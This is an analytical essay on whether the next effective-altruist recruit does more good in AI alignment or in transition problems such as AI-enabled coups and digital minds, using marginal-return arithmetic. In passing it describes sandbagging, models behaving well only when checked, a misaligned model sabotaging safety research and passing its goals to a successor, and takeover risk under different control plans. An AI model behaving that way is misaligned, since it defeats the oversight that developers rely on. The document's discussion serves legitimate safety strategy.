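# Diminishing returns to alignment research as a reply to the charge that broader AI agendas dilute safety work

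## The dispute and the terms it uses

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a human expert. One danger is that such systems, or superintelligent ones that might follow them, will pursue goals nobody meant to give them and take control of the world from people. Alignment research is technical work that tries to prevent this by making AI reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

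Much of the early work came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. They now disagree about where new recruits should work. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), one of the movement's founders, proposed that it take on a much wider set of problems that AGI will raise. He claimed that people who work on these problems will generally do more good than extra people in AI safety. Critics think this would draw effort away from the problem they consider most important. One reply, based on economics, is that alignment research has grown so much that an extra person there now achieves less than they would on problems that almost everybody ignores.

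### Alignment research and transition problems

A typical alignment problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test so that its developers underestimate its abilities. A researcher might train a model to sandbag and then look for a sign of the sandbagging. If the sign is reliable, developers can check other models for it.

Transition problems are the problems that the arrival of AGI raises, apart from takeover by misaligned AI. They include the treatment of digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own), mass persuasion by AI, the governance of space, and AI-enabled coups. Coups are the clearest case of a problem that alignment does not cover. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. An army of AI systems aligned with one person removes that check because it obeys that person's orders. *Extreme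 power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts the wider danger of a few people making all the important decisions about the future among the world's most pressing problems. The organisation's top-rated problem is still takeover by power-seeking AI.

The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. MacAskill lists auditing models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model serve somebody's secret purpose) as a measure against coups, but an alignment team could run the same audit for its own reasons. RobertM, who works at the non-profit Lightcone and commented on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, builds AI tools for better reasoning and coordination. MacAskill counts this work among his additional causes, but RobertM does it to make human survival more likely. The terms also vary. "AI safety" usually covers alignment research plus governance work aimed at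 the same danger, and *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* uses "post-alignment problems" for roughly the set of transition problems.

### Objection, reply and rejoinder

The dilution objection is the claim that broadening the agenda to transition problems weakens the effort against misaligned AI. Several critics each make part of this argument, and none of them uses the word "dilution", so any full statement of it is partly a reconstruction.

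*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that preparing for AGI involves much more than alignment. Greg Colbourn supplied the premise about stakes by replying in the comments that AI takeover "overwhelms concern for all of the other issues", because most of them arise only if humans control superintelligence. He put the chance of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence. RobertM reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, which is that humans will lose control to superintelligence whether or not it is friendly, so most items on MacAskill's list matter only as far as they help to produce a friendly one.

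The premise that suitable people are scarce comes from cb, a commenter on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. cb granted that digital minds and similar topics may be about as important as AI safety, but would not want marginal talent to move there. cb argued that the new fields have few mentors and poor feedback, so a newcomer can easily achieve nothing or do harm, and that the rare people with the judgement to cope are also those who would be most useful in AI safety.

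Together, these pieces make a fairly strong argument. If misaligned AI takes over, work on coups or digital minds achieves nothing. Few people could do either alignment work or work on these transition problems well, so each of them who moves to a transition problem leaves a gap in the alignment work that everything else depends on.

Dilution might also work through politics rather than headcount. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that anyone can solve some transition problems without a pause in AI development lasting decades. A movement built around solving them would include people whose livelihoods and status depend on having solutions, and they might then resist the pause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a related complaint about credibility, but it criticizes safety advocates who opine on housing or the Middle East. It gives the dilution objection very little support beyond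 the general idea that different causes draw on the same limited public attention.

Defenders of the wider agenda can accept that alignment is the most important problem and still argue that the next person should work on something else. They appeal to diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The commenter calebp judged that work on democracy, persuasion and coups is "likely more useful on the margin" than additional alignment or safety work. MacAskill, defending the search for new priorities, cited "diminishing returns within any one area".

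Fin Moorhouse argued to Colbourn that a risk that would undo everything else does not automatically deserve all the money. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, Moorhouse said, but no couple spends the whole budget on car safety. Colbourn called the analogy stupid, since crashes are unlikely, and proposed a couple in which one partner is about to leave on a Mars mission that half the engineers on the guest list think is a death trap. Moorhouse was right about the general principle, but Colbourn was right that how much money a risk deserves depends heavily on how likely it is.

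Moorhouse then compared someone who puts the probability of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If tractability and neglect are equal, the first person should value takeover work 60 times as highly as the second does, and other work about 0.4 times as highly. It is more useful to compare how the first person should value the two kinds of work. If the stakes are also equal, takeover work has a 60% chance of mattering and other work has a 40% chance, so the first person should value takeover work only 1.5 times as highly as other work. A modest difference in how neglected the two are could reverse that ranking.

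The philosopher Toby Ord took the argument further. Suppose there is a 90% chance of AI takeover and, if takeover is avoided, a 90% chance of squandering most of the future's value. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Solving either problem raises it to 10%, whereas halving both risks raises it to about 30%. MacAskill offered a less symmetrical version, in which a 90% risk of takeover and the loss of half the remaining value to other problems leave the future with 5% of its potential value. Eliminating takeover risk would raise that to 50%, and halving both losses would raise it only to 41%. MacAskill still favoured a mixture, because halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

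This is a good argument against devoting all effort to preventing takeover forever, but a weaker one about what the next person should work on. On MacAskill's figures, halving takeover risk alone raises the expected value from 5% to 27.5%, while halving the other loss alone raises it to 7.5%. The first gain is nine times the second, so somebody who accepts these numbers should start with takeover unless halving that risk takes more than nine times as much effort as halving the other loss.

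The reply to this is that alignment is far from solved and short of resources. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates at least a 25% probability of human extinction on the present path. Dickens also estimates that capabilities spending, the money and labour that go into making AI more powerful, is about 100 times spending on alignment. Colbourn makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown that aligning a superintelligence is possible even in principle. Moorhouse, who is on the other side of the argument, also called the work going into preventing takeover "embarrassingly inadequate" to the importance of the problem.

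Some of these critics are not asking for more alignment researchers, though. Colbourn wants a global moratorium on superintelligence. Dickens, commenting under *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* in April 2026, ranked the groundwork for a pause at least as high as the top causes on MacAskill's list. Proving that alignment research is crowded would not answer someone who wants the next recruit to work on a treaty.

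### Marginal return and its three factors

The reply depends on the difference between marginal and average return. The marginal return is the good done by one more unit of effort, such as a researcher or a dollar. The average return is all the good done so far divided by all the effort so far. Suppose the first 100 researchers in a field remove ten percentage points of some risk and the next 100 remove two. The average is 0.06 points per researcher across all 200, but only 0.02 across the second 100, and the 201st researcher will probably remove less. A graduate choosing a career needs an estimate for the 201st researcher, and the field's past record is a poor guide to that.

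Effective altruists usually estimate marginal returns by breaking them into three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula for the expected benefit of a dollar of research, which gave the middle factor a mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours then published a quantitative version based on Cotton-Barratt's work:

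good done per extra unit of effort = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra unit of effort)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds by construction. The first factor is scale, the good that would come from solving the problem. The second is tractability, how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort solves. The third is neglectedness, which is high when a problem receives little effort. One person who joins ten others increases the effort by 10%, while one who joins a thousand increases it by 0.1%.

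To get an actual number one has to assume something about how progress depends on effort. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of effort yields the same amount of progress. Write R for the effort so far, V for the value at stake in the whole problem, and k for tractability. The share of the problem solved is then k × ln(R) plus a constant. The slope of ln(R) is 1/R, so the marginal return is

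V × k / R

If a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, k = 0.1, and 100 people are working on it, the next person adds 1,000 × 0.1 / 100, or 1 unit. Once the field has grown to 1,000 people, the next person adds 0.1 units. Each doubling of the field solves about another 7% of the problem (0.1 × ln 2), but takes twice as many new people as the one before.

One reason to expect returns to look like this is that we often don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose a research problem is solved once total effort passes some threshold between ten and a million person-years, and every doubling in that range is equally likely to contain the threshold. The range spans about 16.6 doublings, so each brings roughly a 6% chance of a solution, and k is about 0.09. Real problems need not follow the curve, but it is a reasonable place to start when their difficulty is unknown.

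*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* builds on the logarithmic assumption to argue that k varies less between problems than people often suppose. Calling one cause 100 times as tractable as another implies that the first is unusually easy, that returns depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, or that the second has no feasible plan. If that is right, scale and neglectedness will often decide a comparison. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, which discusses rough calculations of this kind, warns against relying on that shortcut for problems such as the allocation of space resources. The stakes there may include many galaxies, but today's researchers may be able to influence only a small part of the problem, and doubling their number would not solve a meaningful share of it.

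### Why the reply needs a comparison

Whether researchers should leave alignment for an alternative depends on whether the marginal return, V × k / R, is now lower for alignment than for the alternative. Diminishing returns alone don't show that anyone should leave, because under the logarithmic assumption returns diminish in every field from the first researcher onwards.

A second problem might be as tractable as the one worth 1,000 units but have only a fifth as much value at stake. If ten people work on it, the next person adds 200 × 0.1 / 10, or 2 units, twice what the same person would add as the 101st researcher in the larger field. If 40 people work on it, the next person adds only 0.5 units and would do more good in the larger field, even though that field is two and a half times as crowded. More generally, if takeover has nine times as much at stake, as on MacAskill's figures, and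 tractability is equal, alignment would have to be more than nine times as crowded before the next person did more good elsewhere.

The formula also helps identify which evidence bears on the dispute. Capabilities spending is not one of its terms, so Dickens's ratio of 100 to 1 can matter only by affecting a term, for instance if faster progress in capabilities makes takeover likelier (a higher V) or makes alignment harder to achieve in time (a lower k). Growth in the alignment field raises R, while good news about alignment may mean there is less risk to remove, which would lower V. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, lists alignment looking more promising among the possible reasons for the movement's shift, along with the speed of AI progress and worries about US governance. Hutchinson suspects that sociological causes may also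 be at work, and is unsure how far to update.

A comparison based on V × k / R can mislead if it ignores absorptive capacity and replaceability. Absorptive capacity is how many more people and how much more money a field can put to good use now. V × k / R grows without limit as R approaches zero, so an empty field scores very high even if it has no organisation to hire newcomers and nobody to train them. MacAskill calls low absorptive capacity the biggest reason for caution about the neglected problems. Replaceability is the degree to which somebody else would do the work if a given person or donor did not. If an AI company would have filled an alignment post with someone nearly as good, the person who takes the job adds only the difference between the two candidates, plus whatever the displaced candidate contributes elsewhere as a result.

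## The case that the next person does more good outside alignment

MacAskill thinks the next person generally does more good in the neglected areas than in technical safety or safety governance, but the shift he proposed in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* is fairly modest. About 15% of people in effective altruism would work mainly on causes outside the movement's traditional ones, rising to 30% or more over time. At least half would keep in mind that they might move into such work within a few years.

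### Training, pay and timing

MacAskill's evidence of neglect is mostly about how people enter each field. Aspiring alignment researchers can apply to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, or to several similar programmes. Hardly anything like that exists for digital minds or AI-enabled coups. At some employers, a technical safety researcher can also start on about $1 million a year including equity, in a high-status job with clever colleagues. He contrasts this with public campaigning, where people earn much less and get a lot more hate.

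High pay supports the case for working outside alignment if it attracts good researchers who have no moral motive, because one of them would then take the job an altruist turns down. But employers also pay this much when good candidates are hard to find, so the salaries don't show that safety has enough people.

He also applies an argument about timing to student groups. The typical member is about 20 and needs roughly three years of preparation before contributing much to AI safety. Students who joined in late 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest, and those who join in December 2026 would start at the end of 2029. If AGI arrives before then, their alignment training will be too late. Many transition problems remain open after alignment has succeeded or failed, and they matter relatively more if AGI arrives slowly, since MacAskill thinks a slow arrival makes takeover less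 likely. He admits that the argument isn't decisive yet, and that a student group that turns away from AI safety now would miss a recruiting boom.

MacAskill also thinks the neglected areas particularly suit effective altruists, because the work there rewards people who change their minds quickly and take unusual ethical questions seriously. But he reports in the same post that effective altruists also tend to be far more valuable than other researchers within AI safety. If both are true, the choice depends on where their advantage is larger, which he doesn't estimate. Someone unusually good at both would also be a serious loss to alignment.

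### The production function

A footnote to the post sketches the economics. MacAskill treats effective altruism as a machine that turns money and labour into good done, and starts from a standard formula called the Cobb–Douglas function:

V = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here V is the total good done, K is the movement's money and L is its labour. A is its culture, institutions and knowledge, which determine how much good it gets from a given amount of money and labour. He sets α below 0.5 because he thinks the work depends more on people than on money.

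Money is a poor substitute for committed people, so he then switches to a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which a parameter ρ controls how easily one input can replace the other. Unfortunately, the formula in the footnote multiplies the two inputs where a CES function adds them. With ρ below zero, as he intends, the misprinted version implies that extra labour reduces the good done. The correct form is

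V = A × [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(υ/ρ), with ρ < 0 and υ < 1

The parameter υ sets the returns to scale. Doubling both money and labour multiplies V by 2^υ, so if υ were 0.5, the movement would do only 1.41 times as much good with twice the resources. MacAskill thinks υ is below 1, at least past some size, because the movement takes its easiest opportunities first. He says he isn't an economist, and he hoped somebody would correct the model.

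This gives limited support to leaving alignment. The equation covers the whole movement and has no separate terms for alignment and the transition problems, so it can't be used to compare their marginal returns. MacAskill uses it to argue that improvements in A become more valuable as K and L grow, because A multiplies everything else. Both inputs are growing. According to the summary of an April 2026 interview by Wiblin, of 80,000 Hours, effective giving had risen by 40–50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion, while the community was growing by about 20% a year. Moving people to more valuable work would count as an improvement in A, but that requires knowing which work is more valuable.

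### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Phil Trammell had tried to answer that two months before the October post. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which they wrote for the research organisation where MacAskill works, splits the value of the long-run future into two factors. S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to lock in a future worth almost nothing. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if civilisation does survive, as a fraction of the best future people could feasibly reach. The authors set that benchmark at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go. Futures without survival add roughly nothing, so the expected value of the future is approximately

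S × F

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point increases that to 0.81 × 0.10, or 8.1%. Raising F by one point instead increases it to 0.80 × 0.11, or 8.8%, which is eight times the gain.

The authors prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the two shortfalls, because this matches the way the three-factor formula measures scale. Cutting the shortfall in survival, 1 − S, by a fraction c raises S by c(1 − S) and so adds c(1 − S)F to the value of the future. Cutting the shortfall in flourishing by the same fraction adds c(1 − F)S. Dividing the second gain by the first gives

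S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

With S at 80% and F at 10%, the ratio is 0.72 / 0.02, or 36. The numerator is the value of raising F to 100%, and the denominator is the value of raising S to 100%. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that eliminating every risk to survival would add only 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add just as much.

| S | F | Gain from one point of F ÷ gain from one point of S | Gain from a 1% cut in F's shortfall ÷ gain from a 1% cut in S's |
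|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.11 |

The top four rows use Forethought's figures, and the bottom two apply the same formula to Ord's and MacAskill's examples of a 90% risk of takeover. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the upper rows and settle on a ratio of about 100.

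MacAskill (2025), *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, introduced the argument to the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, a full-time alignment researcher objected that the chance of survival is far below its ceiling. The researcher argued that the people who study the problem longest become the most pessimistic, and that nobody who has looked at the details can defend a risk estimate below 10%. Another reader replied that MacAskill's own example assumes a 20% risk, and that the argument only requires survival to be closer to its ceiling than flourishing is. The researcher then agreed to tilt "a little" towards flourishing.

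The ratio is therefore above one whenever S is higher than F, but it shrinks quickly as the risk of catastrophe rises. With F at 10%, a 60% risk lowers it from 36 to 6, and a 90% risk lowers it to 1. MacAskill accepts that the argument doesn't hold for people who think catastrophe is very likely.

The estimate of F is even harder to check. MacAskill argues for a low figure by analogy. Medieval peasants might have taken a rich modern country for Cockaigne, their mythical land of plenty, but nobody who lives in one thinks it is perfect. He suspects that a future that looks like utopia to us could likewise miss most of what was possible. This is a decent reason to doubt that F is near 100%, but hardly a reason to prefer 10% to 50%. With S still at 80%, raising F from 10% to 50% cuts the ratio from 36 to 4.

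Another objection is that surviving until 2100 isn't enough, because civilisation could still destroy itself later. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of surviving this century and the value of flourishing by the same proportion, so they don't change the comparison. His arithmetic holds if nobody can do much about those later risks today, which the *Supplement* assumes for simplicity.

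### Which worlds get saved

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that S × F overstates the value of work on survival, because a world that needs saving is probably in poor shape. They imagine two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible value, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. On average the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as before. But if someone's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world. The expected value of the future it saved is therefore only 1.9% of the best feasible value, so preventing a catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests.

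The size of this discount depends on assuming that bad management makes catastrophe 19 times as likely. If the risks were 15% in the well-run world and 25% in the badly run one, the saved future would be worth 7.75%, and the discount would be less than a quarter. One commenter made roughly this point about AI, arguing that how hard alignment is and how fast AI can improve itself may have little to do with how well society would use the future. MacAskill answered that if one person's effort made the difference, alignment can't have been impossibly hard and nobody else had done the necessary work, which suggests a badly run world. That seems partly right, but even a fairly sensible world might overlook something that one researcher happens to find.

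Another commenter thought narrowly saved worlds might be better than average, because the competition between companies and countries that makes AI more dangerous has also produced much of human progress. MacAskill doubted that competition would keep driving progress after AGI, partly because societies would no longer differ much in how fast they make scientific discoveries. He also said he felt "really torn" about centralisation. The *Supplement* mentions a technical reason to expect saved worlds to be better. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, takeover is more likely, but each unit of computing power could also produce more value in a future that goes well.

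Forethought also discounts survival work because another civilisation might replace ours. It thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would probably build a civilisation eventually. It estimates an about even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. This discount applies much more to pandemics than to alignment, because a misaligned AI that had taken over would still be here to prevent any successor, and might also take the space aliens would have used.

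### Neglectedness and tractability

MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, after adjusting for the quality of the people and money involved. With logarithmically diminishing returns, the next unit of effort on flourishing is therefore 10 to 100 times as valuable as one on survival, other things being equal. They call the range a "rough guesstimate" and don't derive it from a count. Their main reason is that most people badly want to survive and few care how distant generations use other star systems. They add that a popular subject can contain neglected problems. Many people work on autocracy, for example, but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

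Other things aren't equal, however, and the authors say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. They think flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. An AI company that worries about takeover can fund alignment research, whereas legal rights for AIs need legislation and the governance of space may need agreement between states. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a reply from Forethought agreed that nobody should expect binding space treaties to hold, but said the main case for studying space doesn't depend on them. Some proposals will also meet resistance, since people who benefit from AI labour have a selfish reason to deny AIs rights.

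Timing is also a problem, despite what MacAskill says about student groups. AI safety took many years to develop as a field, and a new one that takes as long may produce nothing useful before superintelligence arrives. The authors accept that work on flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Some questions, such as who should own distant star systems, may come up so late that AI systems do most of the thinking and early human work becomes irrelevant. Forethought replies that work on some of these problems could still have a high expected value after a 90% discount for this possibility.

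The *Supplement* implies a baseline of about 10% of a problem solved per doubling of effort. For a problem 100 times less tractable, each doubling solves 0.1%, so a thousandfold increase in effort solves about 1%. On the 80% and 10% figures, solving that 1% adds more than a third as much value as eliminating every risk to survival, which helps explain why the hundredfold disadvantage doesn't deter the authors. But if flourishing now gets a hundredth of the effort that survival gets, the thousandfold increase would take ten times the effort survival gets now.

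Their main reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. They were "very sceptical" about the area in its early days, and say that events proved them wrong. A decade ago, somebody who wanted to work on AI takeover had almost nowhere to go except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For the transition problems, they now suggest starting with small versions. Countries will soon have to decide who can mine asteroids, for instance, and those decisions may set precedents for the rest of space. The history is encouraging, but AI safety advanced partly because progress in machine learning gave researchers better ideas about what to try, and a newcomer to space governance can't count on similar help.

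Work on flourishing could also make the future worse. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* noted that giving digital minds rights might protect them from harm, but might also leave humans outnumbered and powerless almost immediately. MacAskill agreed that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might not be robustly good. This could make the work much less tractable. If 60% of the work helps and 40% is equally harmful, net progress is only a fifth of what it would be if all of it helped. Survival work could also do harm because, as another commenter pointed out, survival is only good if the future is good.

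Forethought concludes that greater neglectedness and lower tractability "approximately cancel out", and that flourishing is a priority at least comparable to survival. This conclusion is oddly modest, because if the two do cancel, the scale ratio of about 100 remains and flourishing should be far ahead. Combining Forethought's ranges with that ratio puts flourishing ahead by a factor of 10 to 1,000. MacAskill says tractability is why he isn't confident that flourishing deserves higher priority. That is reasonable, but it means he doesn't fully trust the product of his own estimates, and other people shouldn't rely on it to choose a career either.

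### From survival to alignment

Even a perfect comparison of survival with flourishing wouldn't compare alignment with transition problems, because survival also includes avoiding engineered pandemics. MacAskill (2026) acknowledges in *Supplement* that the boundary is awkward in other ways. An AI takeover that destroys almost all value counts as a failure to survive, but one that leaves something worthwhile counts as a reduction in flourishing. Human coups can also fall on either side, depending on how much value they leave.

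Some work helps with both survival and flourishing. MacAskill lists AI character, the personality and dispositions that developers give their models, separately from AI safety. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports his view that it is one of the most important and neglected influences on the future. A model with good character might be less likely to seize power, which would raise S, and might give better advice afterwards, which would raise F. The alignment researcher who objected to MacAskill's view of survival called aligning AGI the crux for both. If so, some of the value counted under flourishing should be credited to alignment research.

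A more serious difficulty is that nobody works on flourishing as a whole. MacAskill has suggested that the value of the future may be the product of how well things go along many dimensions. Suppose there are ten, including digital minds and the distribution of power, and each is at 80% of its best level. Flourishing (F) is then 0.8^10, or about 11%, close to the figure in his example. If survival (S) is also 80%, and all the risk to it comes from misaligned AI, then completely solving one of the ten problems multiplies the value of the future by 1.25, and so does eliminating the risk of takeover. The large ratio between flourishing and survival comes from combining all ten problems, but a recruit choosing between alignment and digital minds faces two problems of equal scale.

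Work on digital minds could still be the better choice, because each of the ten problems gets only part of the small effort devoted to flourishing. If digital minds were 200 times more neglected than alignment and 50 times less tractable, the next person would do four times as much good there as in alignment. If digital minds were only 20 times more neglected, they would do two and a half times as much good in alignment.

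## The case that alignment still deserves the next person

In 2023, people who urged others to join alignment research could simply point out that hardly anyone was doing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a count of about 300 alignment researchers worldwide was plausible, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven. He thought much of the work was theory with little connection to real models, and he expected the techniques in most of the rest to fail on systems smarter than their supervisors. The best plan he could find, which he called embarrassing, was to keep improving existing methods as models advanced and to get AI to help. But he thought the problem was solvable. He argued that the effort so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure was hardly evidence that a serious attempt would fail.

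The claim about numbers is now out of date. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team with a fifth of its computing power and a four-year deadline. Jan Leike, who was to co-lead it, now runs the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger leads another team that stress-tests alignment methods. Researchers routinely experiment on real models, as Aschenbrenner hoped. The plan has changed much less. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, ends with a chapter called "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it".

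People who would still send the next person into alignment now make four main arguments: the hardest part of the problem is almost untested, more effort still reduces the risk a lot, a takeover would waste most work on transition problems, and alignment research becomes more productive as models come to resemble the dangerous ones.

### Overseeing systems smarter than people

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. As long as a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, developers can find faults and train them away. Once nobody can follow a system's work, they lose that check and can't reliably tell whether a fix has worked. Scalable oversight research tries to extend human supervision to such systems, often by using trusted AI to help judge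 the work of stronger AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the task to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

A model might also behave well wherever people can check it and badly elsewhere. Early in 2024 Hubinger described three ways this could become catastrophic and gave each a probability:

- Training on text might by itself produce a misaligned agent. He gave this 5–10% and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
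- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might bring out a misaligned persona. He gave this 10–15%. Developers have met such personas, but only ones that were easy to catch.
- Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, might reward a model for acquiring money and power. He gave this 20–25%, and in late 2025 he thought developers had done too little of this training to find out.

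The only estimate he reports lowering is for the danger that worried him least.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) is more optimistic than Hubinger but makes the same distinction. He wrote in January that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told the AI news site Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability (*No, alignment isn't solved*).

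Leike's description soon became outdated in mathematics. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November 2026, Christiano could point to hundreds of results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. But people and computers can check a proof even if no human could have found it. Business strategy and alignment research seldom allow such a clean check, so success in mathematics is only weak evidence that oversight will work in those fields.

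This argument shows that much of the risk may remain (a high V in the formula V × k / R), but not that another researcher can do much about it. Leike reports that Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers focused for much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where there is no simple test of a good answer. They made little progress and weren't sure why. In 2023, Aschenbrenner could blame slow progress on lack of effort. That explanation is weaker now, so a low k is a more serious possibility.

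Greenblatt's experience is more encouraging. He told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he'd hoped. If he is right, alignment can be crowded overall while its hardest part is still short of people. Someone choosing between alignment and digital minds should then use the figures for scalable oversight, because the average for the whole field would make that work look more crowded than it is.

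Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at Redwood, disagrees. He left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks Anthropic should continue, since it would be terrible if everybody quit, but he also thinks current investment is working and other people should do something else. His objection is better than pointing out that current models behave well, because it addresses the marginal return on alignment work.

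His reason is that each aligned model can help align a successor that is only slightly smarter. Hubinger agreed that current investment is enough for current models, but he worries about what happens if one model in the sequence is misaligned. That model could sabotage safety research and give its successor its own goals, even if it were never powerful enough to take over. Developers can look for such sabotage, and Garriga-Alonso expects them to catch it. They therefore disagree mostly about whether checks that work today will still work on models that are better at deception.

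David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has gone further than most, cutting his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI, even with no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer. On his new figures, V, the most that all future alignment work could achieve, is about a seventh of what he used to think. A 5% chance of extinction is still enormous, but a sevenfold fall in V matters a great deal when the next person could work on something else.

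### How far effort lowers the risk

Greenblatt thinks the risk of takeover is "very elastic to how much people try". *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, from one where people try very hard to one where they hardly try at all.

| Plan | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Slow AI down and invest heavily in safety for about ten years |
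| B | The US government | Secure one to three years of lead time for focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend a lead of two to nine months on alignment, then hand the work over to AI, perhaps clumsily |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Use limited computing power to reduce risk and prepare for a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Mainly try to increase political will |

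He put the risk of takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Plan D is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to get safety measures adopted.

He has since become less optimistic about Plan A. In July 2026 he co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. At that time he estimated the risk at about 19% under Plan A and still about 45% under Plan D. By those estimates, moving from D to A would remove about 26 percentage points of risk, down from 38.

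That is still a large reduction, but the plans differ in political will and in the time available for safety work. Adding one alignment researcher would not provide ten more years or secure a treaty with China. The estimates also don't separate the effect of the extra years from the effect of additional researchers.

A rough upper limit comes from assuming that labour explains the whole reduction and that Plan A involves 100 times as much alignment work as Plan D. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the work would then remove about 3.9 points of risk. If the field had 1,000 people, the next one would remove about 0.0056 points, which is a one in 18,000 chance of preventing a takeover. If three-quarters of the reduction came from the extra time and the treaty, that chance would be about one in 70,000.

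Either number would be an extraordinary achievement for one career by ordinary standards. But the size of the field and the hundredfold increase are made up, and someone working on coups might have an equally impressive number. Greenblatt's estimates are good evidence that something can be done about takeover, but very few people who want a broader agenda deny this.

They also support several kinds of work besides alignment research. Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where employees and leaders of AI companies matter most. His colleague Buck Shlegeris has said that researchers already know of about 40 measures, none especially hard, that would probably deal with much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will bother to adopt. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible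 but won't come about without regulation, as Transformer reported. If they are right, the best recruit might be an engineer who gets a known safeguard into use, or somebody who persuades a legislature to require it.

### What a takeover would waste

Colbourn's claim that takeover overwhelms the other issues depends on order, since people have to avoid a takeover before they can settle most of the rest. A product like Forethought's S × F shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that people avoid a takeover, and q the probability that, having avoided it, they also avoid disaster from the transition problems. Their chance of getting through both is

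p × q

An alignment researcher who raises p by a small amount a adds a × q to that chance. Someone who works on transition problems and raises q by b adds b × p. The danger of takeover multiplies the value of transition work by p, which is zero only if takeover is certain. Similarly, alignment work is worth less if a dictator is likely to misuse the aligned AI.

Greenblatt's estimates make the comparison fairly close. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at 35% and the chance of all catastrophes, including takeover and very bad human power grabs, at 50%. That makes p 65% and q about 77%. Raising p by one point therefore improves the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.77 points, while raising q by one point improves it by 0.65.

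Eliminating takeover would raise the overall chance from 50% to 77%, while eliminating the other catastrophes would raise it to 65%. The first gain is 1.8 times the second. With Colbourn's 90% chance of takeover and the same q, the first gain would be 30 times the second. Even an advantage that large for alignment is finite, so it still makes sense to ask how crowded and how tractable each kind of work is.

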